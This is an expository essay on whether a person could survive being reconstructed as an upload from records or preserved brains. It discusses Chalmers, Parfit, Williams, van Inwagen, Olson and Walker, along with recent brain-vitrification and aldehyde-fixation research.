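# Reconstructive uploading: can a person survive being rebuilt from records and brain traces?

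## Chalmers's question and the ideas it depends on

An upload is a computer system that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. Most proposals for making one begin with the brain, which engineers would scan in fine detail or replace piece by piece. Reconstructive uploading begins with records of the person, so it might work for people who died before anyone thought of preserving their brains. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered such a reconstruction of Einstein in *The Singularity*, an article mostly about superhuman machine intelligence. He asked whether the machine would be Einstein if it were a functional isomorph of him, meaning that its parts had the same causal organization as his brain, whatever they were made of. On what Chalmers calls the optimistic view, switching it on would be like waking Einstein from a long coma. On the pessimistic view, what survives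 would be at best a copy.

The records Chalmers has in mind include brain scans and other medical data, any remaining genetic material, audio and video, the person's own writings, and what other people said about them. He grants that this evidence may look limited. But a human brain cannot have just any structure, so he thinks even limited evidence may rule out a great many candidates and allow a good deal of reverse engineering. He imagines a superintelligence doing the work, meaning a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. With extensive video and detailed brain images, it might in principle arrive at "something close to a functional isomorph". He does not estimate how far the constraints narrow the range of candidates. The records would also have to supply whatever was peculiar to Einstein, since the structure that all human brains share cannot.

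In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answers 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers called the Einstein case an "obvious homage" to "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", a 1981 piece by Douglas Hofstadter, in whose AI laboratory he had been a graduate student. Hofstadter is a convinced optimist. In an exchange on Tal Cohen's book site, he held that a person's pattern, wherever it exists in fine enough detail, is the soul itself and not a "mere simulation" of it. He sees only a difference of degree between a crude simulation and the full thing. Chalmers is much less sure, and spends most of his discussion working out what an optimist and a pessimist would each have to accept.

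### Kinds of uploading, and whether an upload would be conscious

The methods differ in what happens to the original brain. In destructive uploading, which many expect to become feasible first, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, and record layer by layer where the neurons lie and how they connect. They then load this information into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. Nondestructive uploading would gather the same information but leave the brain working. It would require something like functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks activity in a living brain, but fine enough to follow individual neurons and synapses. In 2010, Chalmers saw no such technology coming soon. Gradual uploading replaces the brain a little at a time. In the most discussed version, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate its behavior and connections, and then replaces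 it. The process repeats until no biological neurons remain.

Activation can follow a scan immediately or after a delay, perhaps of decades if the brain has been in cryonic storage. A stored brain scan is a record, so reconstructive uploading overlaps with the other kinds of uploading. Rebuilding someone from letters and film is a stranger proposal, because the makers would never examine the brain.

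None of these methods has to produce an exact replica. The commentator Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that copying a human being exactly might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers answered that an upload need only match the essential components of the mind to within something like background noise. It would then do things that the person might have done in a similar situation, though not always what they would have done. This looser standard helps anyone working from incomplete records, but only to a limited extent, because a machine that writes like Einstein could still differ from him internally by far more than noise.

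Chalmers divides the question "will I survive?" into two: will the upload be conscious, and will it be me?

Theorists disagree about whether consciousness depends on biology or, as functionalists hold, on causal organization. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. Behavior never changes, because each new part affects its neighbors just as the old one did, and at the end the person still claims to be conscious. If consciousness disappeared along the way, the loss would be either sudden or gradual. A sudden loss would mean that replacing one neuron, or an even smaller part, ended consciousness entirely. If the loss were gradual, the person would at some stage see only in black and white, for example, while insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to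 believe and concludes that full consciousness most plausibly remains throughout. He does not claim to have proved this, since it is still logically possible that the process turns people into zombies, beings that behave as we do but feel nothing. The argument also covers only functional isomorphs, systems with the same causal organization as the original, so it applies to a reconstruction from records only if the records were good enough to reproduce that organization.

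### What makes someone the same person

A conscious upload might still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin whose brain and body match his own molecule for molecule. The twin has the same causal organization as he does and, if the functionalists are right, the same conscious states. The two are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, because they are two people. Chalmers would live if someone killed the twin, and he would die if someone killed him and spared the twin. So the same organization may be enough for the same kind of consciousness, but it is not enough for identity. Better records and engineering therefore cannot settle whether the rebuilt Einstein is Einstein, since at best they would give him the same organization and conscious states as the original, which the twin has without being Chalmers.

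Something other than likeness must link a person to their later self, and philosophers disagree about what. Biological theorists think the brain or the living organism must survive intact, so they will probably regard uploading as death. Psychological theorists require psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, belief, intention and character in which earlier states cause later ones. They tend to accept uploading as survival if they accept that an upload can be conscious. Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if it is related closely enough. On this view, the upload is the closest continuer if the original brain is gone, but the biological person is if that brain is still alive.

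Our intuitions about whether a person would survive may be unreliable. In 1970 Bernard Williams described two cases, one in which a later person has someone's psychology but not their body, and one in which the reverse is true. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* traces the suspicion that cognitive bias shapes our judgments about such cases back to Williams. This is awkward for everyone in the debate, because most of their evidence consists of judgments about imagined cases.

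Professional philosophers are divided too. In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed 931 of them. According to Chalmers, 34% accepted or leaned toward a psychological view of identity and 17% toward a biological one. The organizers did not ask about uploading, but they did ask about the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a person and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate out of new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% said the person survives and 31% said the person dies. Most supporters of a psychological view chose survival (67% to 22%), and most supporters of a biological view chose death (70% to 12%).

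The 2020 survey included a question about uploading itself, worded in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned toward death and 27.5% toward survival. The teletransporter divided the 2020 respondents more evenly, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival. The pool was broader than in 2009, but in comparable departments opinion had moved only a few points. The difference between the two questions makes sense because a teletransported person still has a living brain and an upload does not. Only 39% of those who answered a separate question accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and someone who doubts that has a reason to call uploading death, whatever their theory of identity. Neither survey had a question about rebuilding a person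 from records.

### Two arguments about Dave

Chalmers uses a man called Dave to make the case for each side. Suppose someone uploads Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. BioDave will naturally think he is the original and DigiDave is a copy, and it is natural to agree that Dave's possessions and friends are BioDave's. So DigiDave is not Dave. If the procedure had destroyed the brain, DigiDave would be just the same. If he is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how BioDave's absence could make him Dave, so destructive uploading does not preserve Dave.

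A closest-continuer theorist can reject the last step, because without BioDave there is no better candidate than DigiDave. But Dave's survival as DigiDave then depends on whether BioDave is alive, which is a fact external to DigiDave, and some find that unacceptable. An optimist could instead say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave lives. However, BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, they are the same person, even though they may soon have quite different thoughts and sensations.

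Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission, in which two or more equally good candidates follow one person. In the standard example, surgeons separate the hemispheres of a brain and put them into different bodies, where each continues to work well and keeps many of the original's properties. Saying that both resulting people are the original is uncomfortable, and picking one is arbitrary. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we do not need to do either. The original's psychological connectedness to each of them is what matters, whether or not numerical identity comes with it. Chalmers suggests we might call this relation survival. On this view, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave but is identical to neither. The pessimist can still hold that DigiDave is not identical to Dave, but this no longer shows that Dave loses anything important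 when his brain is destroyed.

The optimist's argument replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same work. Daveₙ is the system after n months. Dave₁ is surely Dave, since a 1% change does not seem enough to make him someone else. Dave₂ is Dave₁ by the same reasoning, and so on up to Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left. If a is b and b is c, then a is c, so Dave₁₀₀ is Dave. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to identify the month in which Dave died. The optimist can then shrink the steps to single neurons, and the objector has to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person, which would make ordinary cell death alarming. A more careful objector says that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies gradually. But our brains replace their own matter over the years, and Chalmers points out that on this view we might also be dying gradually in ordinary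 life.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives a hundred months of replacement, he should survive the same process done in hours, particularly if he is awake and has a single stream of consciousness throughout. If he survives that, it is hard to see why he would not survive replacement in minutes or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which is instant destructive uploading, and the argument concludes that Dave survives this too. Chalmers takes the two arguments to be irreconcilable. He is right if survival requires being numerically the same person, but someone who follows Parfit in separating survival from identity could accept both conclusions.

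The pessimist can best resist the argument at its last step, from very fast replacement to instant replacement. Perhaps the intermediate systems carry identity from the old brain to the new one. Many people think this way about the ship of Theseus. If its owners replace the planks one by one, it remains the same ship, even if the work takes only days, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers is wary of the comparison because the question about the ship, unlike the one about Dave, seems to be only about how we use words.

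The 2012 exchange clarified the role of the intermediate systems. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider had objected that even gradual uploading contains a "dramatic moment" at which the computer assembles the data and the isomorph comes into existence. Chalmers replied that they had the wrong process in mind. In gradual uploading, the system is 100% biological, then 99% biological and 1% silicon, then 98% and 2%, and so on, with a working isomorph of the original present the whole time. Barry Dainton, another commentator, accepted gradual uploading and rejected destructive uploading, as the pessimist does. His reason was that only gradual uploading preserves a stream of consciousness, or at least the potential for one. Chalmers agreed that such continuity is good evidence of survival, but he would not rule out that psychological links of Parfit's kind are enough without it.

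### From Dave to Einstein

A rebuild from records has nothing that corresponds to Dave₁ through Dave₉₉. Einstein died in 1955, and no partly silicon Einstein thinks or remembers anything between then and the day someone starts the machine. Even if engineers built the machine in a hundred stages, a machine that was one-third complete would not be Einstein with a third of his brain replaced. The gradual argument is persuasive because at each step we see a living person undergo a trivial change and cannot believe that it was fatal. A rebuild has no living person at each step and no continuous stream of consciousness. The comparison with coma helps the optimist a little, since coma patients also lose consciousness and we do not doubt that the same person wakes, but a coma patient's brain continues to exist throughout.

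An optimist therefore needs a longer argument to conclude that Einstein could survive through reconstruction. The argument moves from gradual uploading to instant uploading, then to delayed uploading from a scan, and finally to delayed uploading from other records. A pessimist who rejects the first step need not consider the rest.

Chalmers judges reconstruction by the same standards as ordinary uploading. He considers a rebuild from brain scans much like any other upload from a scan, except that there is a delay and the original may go on living in the meantime. Those who think a person survives nondestructive uploading, perhaps through fission, will naturally say the same of reconstruction. Closest-continuer theorists, who think a person survives only destructive uploading, can accept reconstruction as survival too if the original is gone. Those who think a person survives neither kind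 of uploading will probably reject it. Chalmers himself leans toward optimism, but he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading and is reasonably confident that a person would survive only if the uploading were gradual.

The abridged version, Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, ends its discussion of reconstruction at this point, while the original article goes on to consider an objection based on twins and the possibility that there is no deep fact about survival. The rule is firmest for brain scans. Chalmers extends it to all other records in a single sentence, saying that much the same options "plausibly apply", and does not discuss how much more a builder would have to guess when working from letters than from a scan.

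## An exact rebuild of Einstein

Suppose the builders make no mistakes. The machine they switch on is a functional isomorph of Einstein as he was shortly before his death, and it is conscious in the way he was. It seems to remember the patent office in Bern, and it distrusts quantum mechanics, as Einstein did. Examining it more closely can't establish whether it is Einstein, since it would pass every test of likeness.

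### The objection from twins

Chalmers raises a worry about reconstruction that applies even if the copy is perfect. He imagines an exact twin of himself, but the argument works equally well with a twin of Einstein. An upload that exactly reproduces Einstein's brain also exactly reproduces the twin's, so it is in effect an upload of both. It cannot be both men, and nothing about it makes it one rather than the other. Chalmers thinks it looks more like a new twin waking up.

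A defender of reconstruction can answer that the builders worked from scans of Einstein, so the causal link runs from him to the upload, even if scans of the twin would have been identical. Chalmers is not satisfied with this, because if a technician has two identical scans on the shelf, it is hard to see how choosing one over the other could produce a wholly different person.

His rejoinder is not decisive, because origins make this sort of difference elsewhere. Photographs of identical twins may match in every detail, yet each shows only the twin who stood in front of the camera. But a photograph of Einstein is only a likeness of him. So far the defender has shown only that the right causal history can make the upload a portrait of Einstein rather than of his twin, and still needs a reason to think it can make the upload Einstein himself.

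In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguished three views about what must cause psychological continuity. On the narrow view, later mental states must come from earlier ones through the normal cause, which for us is the continued existence of the brain. On the wide view, any reliable cause will do, and on the widest view, any cause will do.

No rebuild from records meets the narrow version. A rebuild from a fine enough scan meets the wide version if the builders' method reliably reproduces the scanned mind. Letters and films are also effects of what Einstein thought and felt, so an exact rebuild from them could meet the wide version too, if the same method would work for other people with comparable archives. If it worked for Einstein but would have failed for almost anyone else, the rebuild would meet only the widest version. Even that version requires some causal link to Einstein's mind,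 and there is none for any part of the upload's mind that the builders guessed correctly by chance.

Parfit thought that any cause was good enough for what matters in survival. He compared an unreliable cause to an unreliable medical treatment, which is as good as any other for the patients it cures. The comparison is fair if the upload has everything that matters in survival. Someone who suspects that the upload is a different person will first want to know whether the original person survived or was replaced.

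### Guy Fawkes and the burned manuscript

Bernard Williams had imagined a man who has the right memories with no known cause in "Personal Identity and Individuation" (1956–57), reprinted in *Problems of the Self* (1973). Charles wakes up one morning with a new character and claims to remember things he never saw or did. In the strongest version of the case, every claim that investigators can check fits the life of Guy Fawkes, who plotted to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. The rest are plausible, and some explain facts that had puzzled historians. We may be tempted to say that Fawkes has come back to life in Charles's body.

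Williams then supposes that the same thing happens to Charles's brother Robert. The brothers cannot both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be in two places at once and the brothers would be one man. Saying that one brother is Fawkes and the other is merely like him would be empty, because nothing determines which is which. The best description is that both have mysteriously become like Fawkes. Charles is related to Fawkes in the same way whether or not Robert has changed, so Williams thinks we should say that Charles has become like Fawkes even when only Charles has changed.

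Williams admits that this is no proof, since we might have good reason to talk differently about one candidate than about two, but he supports it with a point about the word "same". Two men living in the same house is different from two men living in exactly similar houses. But saying that two men have the same character only means that their characters are exactly similar, and he finds this true of memories too. He concludes that only the body lets us distinguish being the same person from being exactly similar, so without it, saying that Charles is Fawkes adds nothing to saying that he is very like Fawkes.

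Unlike Charles's memories, the rebuilt Einstein's come from the original person's memories, by way of the archive. A causal theorist can therefore distinguish him from someone who merely resembles Einstein, even though Einstein's body has not continued. This doesn't solve the problem Robert raises, because the builders can use the archive to make two Einsteins. The account also still depends on a body. Williams observes that historians can assemble Fawkes's deeds into one life only because witnesses saw one body perform them. The letters, films and scans likewise form a single archive because people traced them to one man's hand, face and skull.

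Peter van Inwagen demands more of the causal link. In "The Possibility of Resurrection" (1978; published in Russian with a later postscript as *Возможность воскресения*, 2023), he imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in Augustine's handwriting. They say that heretics burned it in 457 and that God remade it the next year. Van Inwagen replies that even God could make only a perfect copy. One monk suggests that God gathered the original atoms and put each back in its place. But then the ink would be where it is because of what God did, not what Augustine did. Similarly, van Inwagen argues, if a father knocks over his daughter's house of blocks and puts every block back where it was, the result is not the house she built.

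He thinks the same is true of people. The atoms in a living body are where they are because of the processes that make up its life. A fresh corpse might live again as the same person, since those processes still largely explain the arrangement of its atoms. Cremation breaks that causal link, and putting the atoms back does not restore it. He also argues that the atoms he had at the age of ten may all have left his body since. If reassembly were enough, God could use them to make a boy who was Peter van Inwagen while the adult was still alive, and the two could truthfully tell each other "you are me".

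Einstein's builders do not even have his atoms. They have an archive that he helped to produce, but that causal link is not enough if people persist as manuscripts do. A photocopy of Augustine's manuscript also owes its pattern to Augustine's hand, and it is not the manuscript. An optimist has to say that people persist more as texts do, since a text survives the burning of any one copy. Van Inwagen became less sure of the details in his 1997 postscript, where he allowed that God might have ways of raising the dead that we lack the concepts to imagine, though he was still inclined to think that some remnant of each person would have to be preserved.

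### Two Einsteins from one archive

Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, tells a story about Wittgenstein that closely fits the Einstein case. The British Wittgenstein Society obtains a detailed scan of Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before his death. Its members want to question him but feel he has suffered enough, so they decide to make a replica and question that instead. The Austrian Wittgenstein Society has a copy of the scan and wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself. Both societies would have to follow exactly the same procedure. If it can bring Wittgenstein back, then bringing him back is no different from making a replica of him, which Olson finds absurd.

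This difficulty arises even if only one society goes ahead, but if both do, there is also a contradiction. Suppose laboratories in Princeton and Zurich each rebuild Einstein from the same archive and switch on their machines at the same moment, so that neither has the better claim to be him. As with Charles and Robert, if both are Einstein, they are the same person, yet one is looking at a lake and the other at a parking lot.

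Someone who treats this as fission will say that Einstein survives as both machines and is identical to neither. This avoids the contradiction, but it also means that the machine now answering questions in Zurich is not the man who wrote the 1905 papers. Ownership is also unclear. Chalmers concedes that if survival is what matters, there are uncomfortable questions about whether an upload has the same rights as the surviving biological person. Two rebuilt Einsteins would at least be on equal terms, but a thousand would also each have the same claim to his name and estate.

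The fission answer also depends on Parfit's view that survival without identity gives us what we care about. Olson tests this by imagining kidnappers who scan his brain without harming it, create a computer person just like him, and let him choose whether they torture that person or the man with his body. If uploading preserved what matters, he ought to be indifferent, but even if he were completely selfish he would far rather they tortured the computer person. Most people would probably choose as he does. But they would be choosing between an upload and their own living body, and Einstein no longer has a living body. Olson answers that he knows of no philosopher who thinks that what matters depends on who else exists, though he admits that his reactions to such cases may be mistaken.

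A closest-continuer theorist can say that one rebuilt Einstein would be Einstein, but that two would tie and neither would be him. Whether the Princeton machine is Einstein then depends on what happens in Zurich. If a power cut had stopped the Zurich project, the Princeton machine would be Einstein. Olson makes a similar complaint about any rule that forbids branching. He argues that a second upload has no effect on the first, so it is mysterious how it could prevent the first from preserving anyone. The theorist could say instead that whichever machine woke first is Einstein, but then a few seconds would decide whether a machine was Einstein.

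*Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) starts from the distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's own manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play exists wherever there is a copy. Walker proposes that "the same person" can likewise refer to a token or a type. A person as a token is a particular body and dies with it, while a person as a type can have many tokens. If a machine destroyed Walker and made a thousand replicas, each would be the same type of person as he was. On this view, it would make no more sense to draw lots to decide which replica was the real Mark Walker than to decide which copy of *Hamlet* was the real play.

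On this account both machines are Einstein the type, and neither is the token that died in 1955. This also weakens the twins objection, because Einstein and his exact twin were already two tokens of one type. But the token does not survive, and many people would say that this was the only survival they wanted. Walker replies that a token can be worth sacrificing. He imagines someone who will have a severe stroke within hours and can choose whether the damaged body or a healthy replica lives on. In his small, informal survey, most people chose the replica. They may have been choosing the better life to leave behind rather than their own survival. Walker tries to rule this out by stipulating that the choice is selfish, but a selfish person who expects to die with the old body has no reason to choose the replica.

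Another weakness of the comparison with plays is that the two Einsteins begin to differ as soon as they wake, while copies of *Hamlet* stay the same. Walker sets this aside by considering only the moment when the replicas wake. But Einstein at 26 was very different from Einstein at 76. A type that requires exact likeness could not include his whole life, and a looser type might include other people who were merely very similar to him.

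Olson thinks the best defense of uploading may be to treat people as stretched out in time, with their youth and old age as parts of them. On this view, there were two Einsteins all along, who shared every stage up to 1955, as two railway lines may share a track before they diverge, so nothing has to be identical with two things. But then the difference between Einstein and a replica is only a matter of which collection of stages we choose to call a person, which is an odd thing for someone's life to depend on. If the stages of one person must be linked by the kind of concern we have for our own futures, the kidnapping case counts against this defense too.

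### Gaps in a life, and things made of matter

Even if only one Einstein were rebuilt, he would have been nowhere for the decades between his death and the rebuild. Corabi and Schneider raise a similar objection to destructive uploading. As Chalmers reports their argument, someone might be in Australia in a biological body and a moment later in the United States as an upload, without passing through the places in between. They hold that objects do not behave like that, at least if we think of them as substances.

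Chalmers answers with the example of Yale University, which by his account moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713. A decree could have moved it, in which case the university changed towns without passing through the land between them. It might also have existed briefly in both places, or for a time in neither. Electronic databases can also jump from one location to another. Corabi and Schneider mean their argument to work for materialists, who do not think that people are fundamental, so it cannot rely on people being more fundamental than universities.

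The example refutes the general claim that objects cannot have gaps, but it gives less support to the claim that a rebuilt Einstein would be Einstein. A decree can move a university because people agree to treat what is in New Haven as the same institution. If a person's survival depends on more than such agreements, Yale is no better a model for it than the ship of Theseus.

Olson suspects that the gaps point to a deeper problem. He thinks that people are material things, and that a material thing must always keep some of its matter from one moment to the next. It can replace all its parts over the years, as we do, but not all at once. On this view, nobody can send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph, and uploading amounts to sending a person that way. If Einstein was an organism, or even just a brain, then no computer could be him, because no computer was ever an embryo in Ulm or a brain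 in Princeton.

Some enthusiasts reply that a person is a pattern, which a brain and a computer can share. Olson finds the literal claim impossible to believe, because people change, as when they fall asleep and wake up, and a pattern cannot. Two copies of *Moby-Dick* share a pattern of words, but the pattern itself never does anything. If someone moves the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the chairs have a new pattern, but the square has not become round. So a person can have a pattern but cannot be one, and the thing that had Einstein's pattern is gone. For the same reason, a person could not be a computer program, if a program is a pattern that many machines can run.

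Much depends on Olson's claim that we cannot replace all our matter at once. The claim is plausible for shoes and dogs, but someone who holds a psychological view will not accept it for people. Dainton thinks people could survive gradual uploading but not the all-at-once kind, and his reason is continuity of consciousness, though Olson doubts that anyone holds this position. Neither Olson's view nor Dainton's supports the claim that the rebuilt Einstein is the original, since the two share no matter and no stream of consciousness.

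### Whether there is a deep fact to find

The two sides could agree on every atom in both machines, how the archive came about and what each machine feels, and still disagree about whether Einstein is back. On the further-fact view, all the physical and mental facts at each time can leave open whether a person survived. Chalmers mainly means that we could know all those facts and still be unable to work out the answer. The view does not require a soul, although a stronger version includes a nonphysical self. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 12% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward a further-fact view. Of these, 33% favored survival in the teletransporter case and 47% favored death, so holding the view does not settle whether a person survives teletransportation.

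If there is a further fact about identity, the choice Williams called empty has a right answer. Perhaps Einstein wakes up in Zurich and a stranger wakes up in Princeton, though no one, including the two of them, could discover this. Chalmers prefers to treat such cases as fission. He thinks that if there is a further fact, a continuous stream of consciousness very probably ensures survival. The rebuilt Einstein has no such stream, so on this view Chalmers leaves it unclear whether Einstein survives reconstruction.

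On the deflationary view, once we know the biological, causal and psychological links, there is no further deep fact about survival. The view denies what Chalmers calls "Edenic" survival, the kind we might have had in the Garden of Eden, in which a self continues over and above those links. On this view, a person who wakes up in the morning is connected to the person who went to bed only by those links. The rebuilt Einstein lacks the biological ones, and Chalmers thinks the loss is small at worst. He concludes that reconstructive uploading would be "reasonably close to as good as ordinary survival".

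This is the most favorable verdict on reconstruction in the 2010 article, and Chalmers reaches it by lowering the standard for ordinary survival. It also assumes that causal and psychological links are worth having even if they aren't signs of a deeper self. In 2012 he came to doubt this assumption. He wrote that he was a little skeptical of Edenic survival, and that if he gave it up he would incline toward an extreme deflationary view. He argued that we care about memory and continuity because we take them as signs that the same self is still there. If there is no such self, they give us little reason for the special concern we have for our own futures. That concern would then be irrational, or at best beyond reason, although he finds it impossible to give up.

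On the extreme view, uploading is on a par with biological survival if we come to care about our uploaded selves much as we care about our biological ones. A person facing the procedure today may or may not have that attitude. The view is harder to apply to Einstein, because he died before anyone could ask whether he would look forward to waking up after being rebuilt.

Bamford and Danaher (2017) argue in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* that personal identity is largely a social construct, so an upload's claim to be a particular person depends on a network of relationships and a shared belief that the person has continued. Their model is the Dalai Lama, whom Tibetan Buddhists recognize as the same figure in one body after another. The public might readily accept a rebuilt Einstein in this way, but the friends and colleagues who knew him are dead, so those who accepted him would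 know him only from the same kind of records his builders used.

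## A rebuild from a scanned or preserved brain

Suppose Ruth has her brain scanned at 50, in enough detail to build a functional isomorph, and the file goes into storage. She dies at 70, and someone starts the upload. It wakes up believing it is 50. It does not know that Ruth's husband died when she was 58, it cannot speak the Portuguese she learned afterwards, and it has never heard of her grandchildren. Although the builders guessed nothing, the upload lacks the last twenty years of Ruth's life.

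The upload lacks Ruth's memories from after 50, as an amnesiac might, but nothing that happened to her in those years has had any effect on it. When people lose years of memory through injury or illness, their families do not conclude that they have died. But their brains lived through those years, which usually leave other effects, such as habits and skills. The woman who dies at 70 and the upload both continue Ruth at 50, but neither continues the other.

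Parfit described a milder case in *Reasons and Persons*. Some sleeping pills leave a person awake for an hour and then erase their memory of the second half. During that half-hour the person is not psychologically continuous with whoever wakes the next morning, yet hardly anyone who takes such a pill thinks they are about to die. Someone who cares only about psychological links can treat Ruth's twenty years as a much larger loss of the same kind, which she could reduce by having a new scan every year. Someone who thinks the brain has to survive will answer that the same brain wakes up after the pill, and that Ruth's brain would not survive however often she was scanned.

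If someone starts the upload on the day of the scan, Ruth at 50 has undergone ordinary nondestructive uploading, which an optimist can call fission. By the time she dies, the upload has lived separately for twenty years, and it is hard to see her death as the moment when she wakes up in the machine. Closest-continuer theories have an odd result here. If the file stays in storage until Ruth dies, the upload may be close enough to count as her. If the upload has been running since the scan, it was someone else for twenty years and would have to become Ruth when she died. Closest-continuer theorists could deny that it ever becomes her, but then her survival depends on whether anyone ran the upload before she died.

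Nobody can yet scan a living brain in such detail. The microscopes that can show individual synapses work on small pieces of dead tissue. A brain preserved at death would at least be up to date, except perhaps for the most recent memories, which may still depend on ongoing brain activity.

### Waking the brain or copying it

Cryonics means storing people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Song and Dever, in *Brain Freeze*, trace the idea to the 1960s. If a later generation reactivates a stored brain, Chalmers thinks it natural to say that the original person survives, as if waking from a long coma. Many pessimists about uploading can agree, because the brain itself continues. If that generation instead builds an upload from the brain without ever waking it, he thinks the result is as good as ordinary uploading. In 2010 he acknowledged that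 nobody knew whether cryonics preserved enough information for reactivation or uploading.

Chalmers also imagines people making several uploads from one preserved brain as scanners improve, and finally reactivating the brain. An optimist can call this fission, while a pessimist will say that only the reactivated person is the original. A closest-continuer theorist has to decide whether a dormant brain is already a candidate for being the original person. If it is, none of the uploads was ever the original, even if nobody ever wakes the brain. If it is not, an upload could be the original for decades and stop being so when the brain wakes.

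This sequence requires a scanner that leaves the brain intact. Today's methods cut or burn away the tissue as they scan it, so the first upload would destroy the preserved brain, which a pessimist thinks is the only thing that could wake up as the original person.

### Vitrification and aldehyde fixation

Ordinary freezing damages a brain because ice crystals tear the tissue and break connections between neurons. Vitrification cools the brain without forming ice. Technicians wash out the blood and replace much of the water in the tissue with cryoprotectants, which work like antifreeze. They then cool the brain until the remaining liquid sets as a glass, in which molecules can no longer move about. Reviving the brain would require warming it fast enough to prevent ice from forming, then washing out the toxic cryoprotectants without letting the cells swell and burst.

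In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), German, Akdaş and colleagues took mouse tissue through this whole cycle. They cut slices a third of a millimeter thick that contained the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and bathed them in rising concentrations of cryoprotectant. They cooled the slices on copper at −196 °C and stored them for between ten minutes and seven days. After rewarming, the neurons fired and signaled to one another. Bursts of stimulation also produced long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists link to learning. At one well-studied type of synapse, responses rose to 138% of their earlier level, compared with 158% in fresh slices, but the difference was not statistically significant.

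Whole brains were harder to preserve, because water leaves through the blood-brain barrier more easily than cryoprotectants enter. When German and colleagues raised the concentration gradually, the brains shrank to less than half their normal mass and never responded again. Alternating the full-strength solution with a rehydrating one worked better, and they stored brains inside the skull at −140 °C for up to eight days. One run in three gave usable tissue. They recorded from slices of these brains and did not revive any mice.

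These results are encouraging for reactivation because neural activity restarted after all movement in the tissue had stopped. Potentiation shows that the tissue can still change in the way learning requires, but nobody tested whether it retained anything the mice had already learned. The slices last only 10 to 15 hours, and the experiment did not reproduce the damage around a natural death.

Shrinkage is also a problem in larger brains. An abstract that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted describes rabbit brains vitrified with a solution called M22. The researchers saw no ice damage, but the brains had shrunk enough to obscure their anatomy. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* explains that this shrinkage makes it hard to tell whether the connectome, the map of a brain's neurons and their connections, has survived. Some of the distortion may be reversible, since partly diluting the M22 restored the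 neurons' normal shape in samples of human cortex.

Aldehyde fixation preserves the brain's structure but kills the tissue. In aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, technicians flush out the blood and pump in a chemical such as glutaraldehyde, which holds proteins in place by forming bonds between them. They can then add cryoprotectants over several hours, slowly enough to avoid severe shrinkage, before cooling the brain. Nectome, an American company, has adapted the method for use after death. According to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026), the company's researchers propose storage at about −35 °C and estimate that key molecules might degrade by 0.1% in 6,000 years. That estimate comes from chemistry rather than from observing brains stored for that long.

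A demonstration on a rat brain shows that fixed tissue can tolerate much more heat than living tissue. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song (2026), who runs Nectome and developed the preservation method, describes putting one half of the brain in a cold store at −32 °C and the other half in an oven at 60 °C overnight. Her visitor, Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, picked slices at random, took them to an outside laboratory for imaging and found almost no difference in quality. Living brain tissue can become permanently unresponsive above 42 °C.

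Reviving a fixed brain biologically would require undoing the bonds throughout it and getting the cells working again, and nobody knows how to do that. Borys Wróbel, Nectome's chief scientist, mentions physical reconstruction as a possibility, but uploading is the more obvious route.

The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether someone thinks they would survive uploading. If they do, they should prefer fixation, because it preserves the brain's structure better. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of the competing methods, identifies aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation as the only one shown to preserve a mammalian connectome. Someone who thinks uploading is death has little reason to want a well-preserved connectome, and should prefer vitrification alone if they want preservation at all.

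### Hayworth's argument

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010, thinks that people who refuse uploading will die of a philosophical mistake. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) describes a man with an aneurysm deep in his brain. Surgeons offer to cool him to 10 °C and stop his blood flow for an hour, during which his neurons will not communicate at all. He decides that his self could not survive this, refuses the operation, and dies when the aneurysm bursts. The operation is real, and hundreds of patients have gone on to lead normal lives after it. Hayworth thinks our grandchildren will see our refusal to be preserved and uploaded the way we see this man's refusal of surgery.

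He distinguishes a "point of view" self, which is whatever someone is experiencing at the moment, from a "memory" self, the store of facts, events, skills and habits built up over a lifetime. He thinks the point-of-view self contains very little that is unique to anyone. Two people who stand in the same corner of a room have nearly the same view. Someone hiking alone could have a stroke that destroyed their understanding of speech and notice nothing until they next heard someone talk. In his view, the memory self makes a person unique, and an upload would have it. He argues that our sense of a constant "being me" is an illusion, like the impression that we see our whole field of vision sharply.

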